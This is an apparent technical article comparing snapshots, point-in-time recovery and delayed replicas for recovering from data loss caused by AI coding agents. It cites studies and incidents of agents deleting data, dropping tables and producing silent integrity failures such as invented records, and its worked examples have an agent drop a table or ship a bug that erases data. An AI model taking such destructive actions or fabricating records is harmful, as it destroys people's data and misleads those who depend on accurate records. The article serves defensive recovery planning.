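The main catalogues of agent incidents don't show which method contains which error, or how soon the error must be noticed. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists who acted, how the failure happened and whether it caused real harm, but the fields it describes don't include the time of detection. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) identified 72 agent incidents with real-world harm. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. They labelled each incident by setting, cause and type of harm, but not by how long it went unnoticed.

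Safety tests have had a similar gap. According to *StepShield* (2026), existing benchmarks measured whether an agent went wrong but not when a detector could have caught it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) does state how long data-handling defects lasted, but it covers only four systems, all built by the group reporting the defects.

The closest figures come from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a study of 36 public incidents involving AI systems. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 72 hours overall, 2 hours for infrastructure faults, and 720 hours (30 days) for faults in the tests meant to measure the system's quality. But the collection isn't limited to agents and includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. Bajaj assigned the labels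 alone, and a second person checked only the type of failure, for 20 incidents. The 72-hour median is therefore weak evidence about agents, although the gap between visible and hidden faults is plausible.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions. Of the 1,504 errors that someone visibly fixed during a session, the agent fixed 91% only after the developer objected and 3% on its own initiative. Agents did better with malformed commands, correcting about 20% of those themselves, probably because the shell reports such errors immediately. A wrong `DELETE`, however, returns a success message. The study includes only errors that developers reacted to in the conversation, so the number they missed is unknown.

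Public reports have the same bias. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, counted 65 incidents in which an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources, and 23 "silent integrity failures", such as invented records or reversals of people's work. Silent damage may be much more common than this ratio suggests, because people can't report damage they haven't found.

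The time it takes to notice an error varies widely. PocketOS's founder noticed his missing database within ten minutes, and the first complaint from an Atlassian customer came after eight. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, describes a background job that did nothing useful for 48 hours in an app he was working on with Claude Code. The job was supposed to update the status of concerts, but it found no results and reported no error, and he had no monitoring or test to catch this.

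Sinch's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* describes an informal LinkedIn poll in which half of the respondents said they would need days or weeks to discover an agent's failure, or would find out from a customer. Sinch sells communication services to businesses, and people who answer such polls are not a representative sample. Until better data exists, the shop should prepare both for losses it notices within minutes and for losses it discovers after a month or more.

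### Three methods side by side

Suppose the shop's database has grown to 2 terabytes. The shop takes a snapshot every six hours and keeps each one for seven days on the same storage volume as the database. It also keeps a 35-day log archive on separate storage, with a base copy taken at 02:00 each night. A delayed replica on its own server runs eight hours behind. All of this is in one cloud account.

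The recovery times below rest on these assumptions:

- Opening a snapshot beside the live database takes 15 minutes.
- Loading a base copy takes five hours, as it did at GitLab in 2018 for a database of about this size.
- The shop writes 11 gigabytes of log an hour and replays 110 gigabytes an hour, GitLab's speed that year, so each hour of log takes six minutes.
- Finding the moment of the error and copying the lost data into the live database takes one hour.

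| | Snapshots | Point-in-time recovery | Delayed replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery point | The last snapshot, which loses 3 hours of changes on average and 6 at most | About a minute before the error | About a minute before the error |
| Recovery time | 1¼ hours | 6 to 8½ hours | 1 to 1¾ hours |
| Longest tolerable detection time | Just under 7 days | 34 to 35 days | 8 hours |
| Running cost | Low: space for changed blocks | Medium: cheap storage for the log and base copies | High: a second server and a full-size disk |
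| Survives a deleted row? | Yes, if the row existed at the last snapshot | Yes | Yes |
| Survives a dropped table? | Yes, as of the last snapshot | Yes | Yes |
| Survives a deleted volume? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Survives a deleted account? | No | No | No |
| Survives slow corruption? | Only if someone notices within a week | Only if someone notices within about five weeks | Only if someone notices within 8 hours |

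The delayed replica survives deletion of the volume that holds the live database and loses almost no data, unless the same `terraform destroy` removes the replica too.

None of the three methods survives the loss of the account in this setup. The shop can fix this by keeping its archive, or at least some full copies, in a second account, ideally under a retention lock.

### An agent drops a table

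At 15:00 an agent tidying up the database drops the table `guarantees` because it looks unused. The shop adds about ten guarantees an hour to this table but seldom reads it, and the program that adds them ignores errors. The table below shows how many guarantees would be lost with each method and how soon after detection the rest would be restored.

| Method | Noticed after 10 minutes | Noticed after 12 hours | Noticed after 40 days |
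|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Loses 30, back in 1 hour 15 minutes | Loses 30, back in 1 hour 15 minutes | Loses everything |
| Point-in-time recovery | Loses at most one or two, back in 7 hours 18 minutes | Loses at most one or two, back in 7 hours 18 minutes | Loses everything |
| Delayed replica | Loses at most one or two, back in 1 hour 47 minutes | Too late | Too late |

The last snapshot before the error was at 12:00, so it lacks three hours of guarantees. Point-in-time recovery takes five hours for the base copy, 78 minutes to replay the log from 02:00 to 14:59, and an hour for the remaining work. When the shop notices the error after ten minutes, the delayed replica still has 7 hours and 50 minutes of log to replay, which takes 47 minutes.

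After 12 hours, at 03:00, the delayed replica can no longer supply the table because it dropped its own copy at 23:00. The other two methods give the same result as before, since the engineers copy back only that table. They can't use the newest base copy, taken an hour earlier, because it doesn't contain the table.

After 40 days, the shop has long since deleted the last useful snapshot, and the log archive has not reached back to the error for five days. The shop could have covered this case by making a full copy on the first of each month and keeping it for 90 days. If the agent dropped the table on the 20th, the copy from the 1st would lack about 4,700 guarantees, and loading it would take most of a working day. That is a poor recovery point, but the shop could probably reconstruct many of the missing guarantees from its orders.

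None of these methods can restore guarantees sold after the drop, because they were never written to the table. One or two guarantees are missing after ten minutes, 120 after 12 hours and 9,600 after 40 days.

### Snapshots and the log work better together

The engineers could also start from the 12:00 snapshot and replay the archived log up to 14:59, as GitLab did for one of its databases in March 2026. Replaying three hours of log takes 18 minutes, so the table would be back after 1 hour and 33 minutes with almost nothing missing. This is a little faster than using the delayed replica, and it works for almost seven days, while the replica works for eight hours. In the worst case, with six hours of log to replay, it takes 1 hour and 51 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 48 minutes for the replica.

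The combination works only if the shop takes its snapshots in a way that lets Postgres use them as base copies, and if the engineers can open them quickly. GitLab once needed over a week to restore a snapshot to a different storage account, and a delayed replica would have been far better in that case. Deleting the volume also deletes these snapshots, so the shop would then have to fall back on the nightly base copy.

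### Slow damage has no single moment to return to

Suppose an agent writes a new account page with a bug that erases a customer's phone number whenever the customer changes anything else. About 20 customers a day lose their numbers, and a clerk notices after 40 days, when 800 numbers are gone.

The oldest state in the archive is 35 days old, from five days after the release. By then the bug had erased 100 numbers, which the shop can't recover from the archive. The other 700 erased numbers are still in that state, and the engineers can copy them into the live database. When damage is slow, the loss therefore grows gradually after the retention period ends, and here the shop permanently loses another 20 numbers with each further day of delay.

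Some customers will have registered after that oldest state and lost their numbers later, so the engineers need a different recovery point for them, perhaps one for each. Google describes the same difficulty in its own recoveries, where each damaged item may need restoring to a different moment. An old copy can also be hard to use if the program or the database's structure has changed since it was made.

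A delayed replica barely helps here. By the time the clerk notices, the replica has already copied all but the last eight hours of damage, so it would save only about seven of the 800 numbers.

### Why not delay the replica by a week?

The table shows what a longer delay costs in replay time and disk space, at the same speeds as before.

| Delay | Replay if the shop notices at once | Log waiting on the replica |
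|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 11 gigabytes |
| 8 hours | 48 minutes | 88 gigabytes |
| 24 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes | 264 gigabytes |
| 3 days | 7 hours 12 minutes | 792 gigabytes |
| 7 days | 16 hours 48 minutes | 1,848 gigabytes |

With a seven-day delay, the waiting log takes up almost as much space as the database. Recovering from the replica would also be slower than loading a base copy and replaying an average of 12 hours of log, which takes 6 hours and 12 minutes. In that time, a replica can replay 62 hours of log, so if its state is more than about two and a half days older than the error, the shop should load the base copy instead.

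The best delay depends on when staff are present to notice an error. If an agent drops a table at 17:00, staff may not discover it until 09:00 the next day, 16 hours later, so an eight-hour delay is too short but a 24-hour delay is enough. A table dropped at 17:00 on Friday may go unnoticed for 64 hours, until 09:00 on Monday, but a delay that long would make most weekday recoveries slow.

The shop can avoid this trade-off by having the hourly check pause the delayed replica whenever a table disappears or shrinks suddenly. The replica then stays paused until somebody arrives, even if that takes all weekend, provided it has room for the log. With this check, an eight-hour delay is ample for sudden losses.

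Such a check will produce false alarms. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team in which two coding agents ran `DROP TABLE` on production systems. Both were removing temporary tables that the developers had just created, and no data was lost. An alert that wakes an engineer for every dropped table would soon become a nuisance. An unnecessary pause only uses some disk space, so the shop can make the trigger for pausing the replica much more sensitive than the one for waking someone.

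### What a small team should pay for

Google calls point-in-time recovery "a chimera" if it must cover all of an application's data stores and also be fast and cheap. Many of its projects instead take snapshots several hours apart and keep them for a few days, and keep cheaper full and incremental copies for longer. Google advises using both approaches where possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shop pays $0.015 per gigabyte a month for backup storage, $0.10 for fast disk space, and $300 for a database server. Suppose also that the week's snapshots occupy 350 gigabytes of fast disk.

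| Protection | Monthly cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots for 7 days | $35 | Fast recovery from recent errors |
| 35-day log archive with nightly base copies | $1,189 | Any moment in the last five weeks |
| The same archive with weekly base copies | $319 | The same moments, but up to a week of log to replay |
| Three monthly copies in a second account | $90 | Losses noticed late, and a deleted account |
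| Delayed replica | $509 | Fast recovery for 8 hours, even after someone deletes the live volume |

With weekly base copies alone, recovery could take almost a day. But the shop can start from a snapshot to recover from errors made in the last week, so it would need the slower recovery only for older errors and for a deleted volume. Snapshots, the cheaper archive and the monthly copies together cost $444. Adding the replica would more than double that bill, mainly to speed up recovery from a deleted volume. The replica is worthwhile if a day without the database would cost the shop thousands of dollars in sales.

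For a team of two or three people, time is probably scarcer than storage. Every method needs its own restore tests, alerts and instructions, and GitLab found in 2017 that several untested methods were little help. Even large companies struggle with this. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports a survey of 804 leaders at companies that use AI agents and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Although 95% had targets for recovery time, only 30% had robust, fully tested ways to roll back an agent's actions. Rubrik, which supported the research, sells such tools and so benefits from a low figure, but the result is consistent with what happened at GitLab.

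Most small teams also have much less than 2 terabytes of data. A 50-gigabyte database loads so quickly that a delayed replica isn't worth its cost. Keeping 35 nightly base copies of it would cost about $26 a month, plus a little for the log. Such a team should start with this archive, a monthly copy in a second account and the hourly check, and should test restoring the database once a month.
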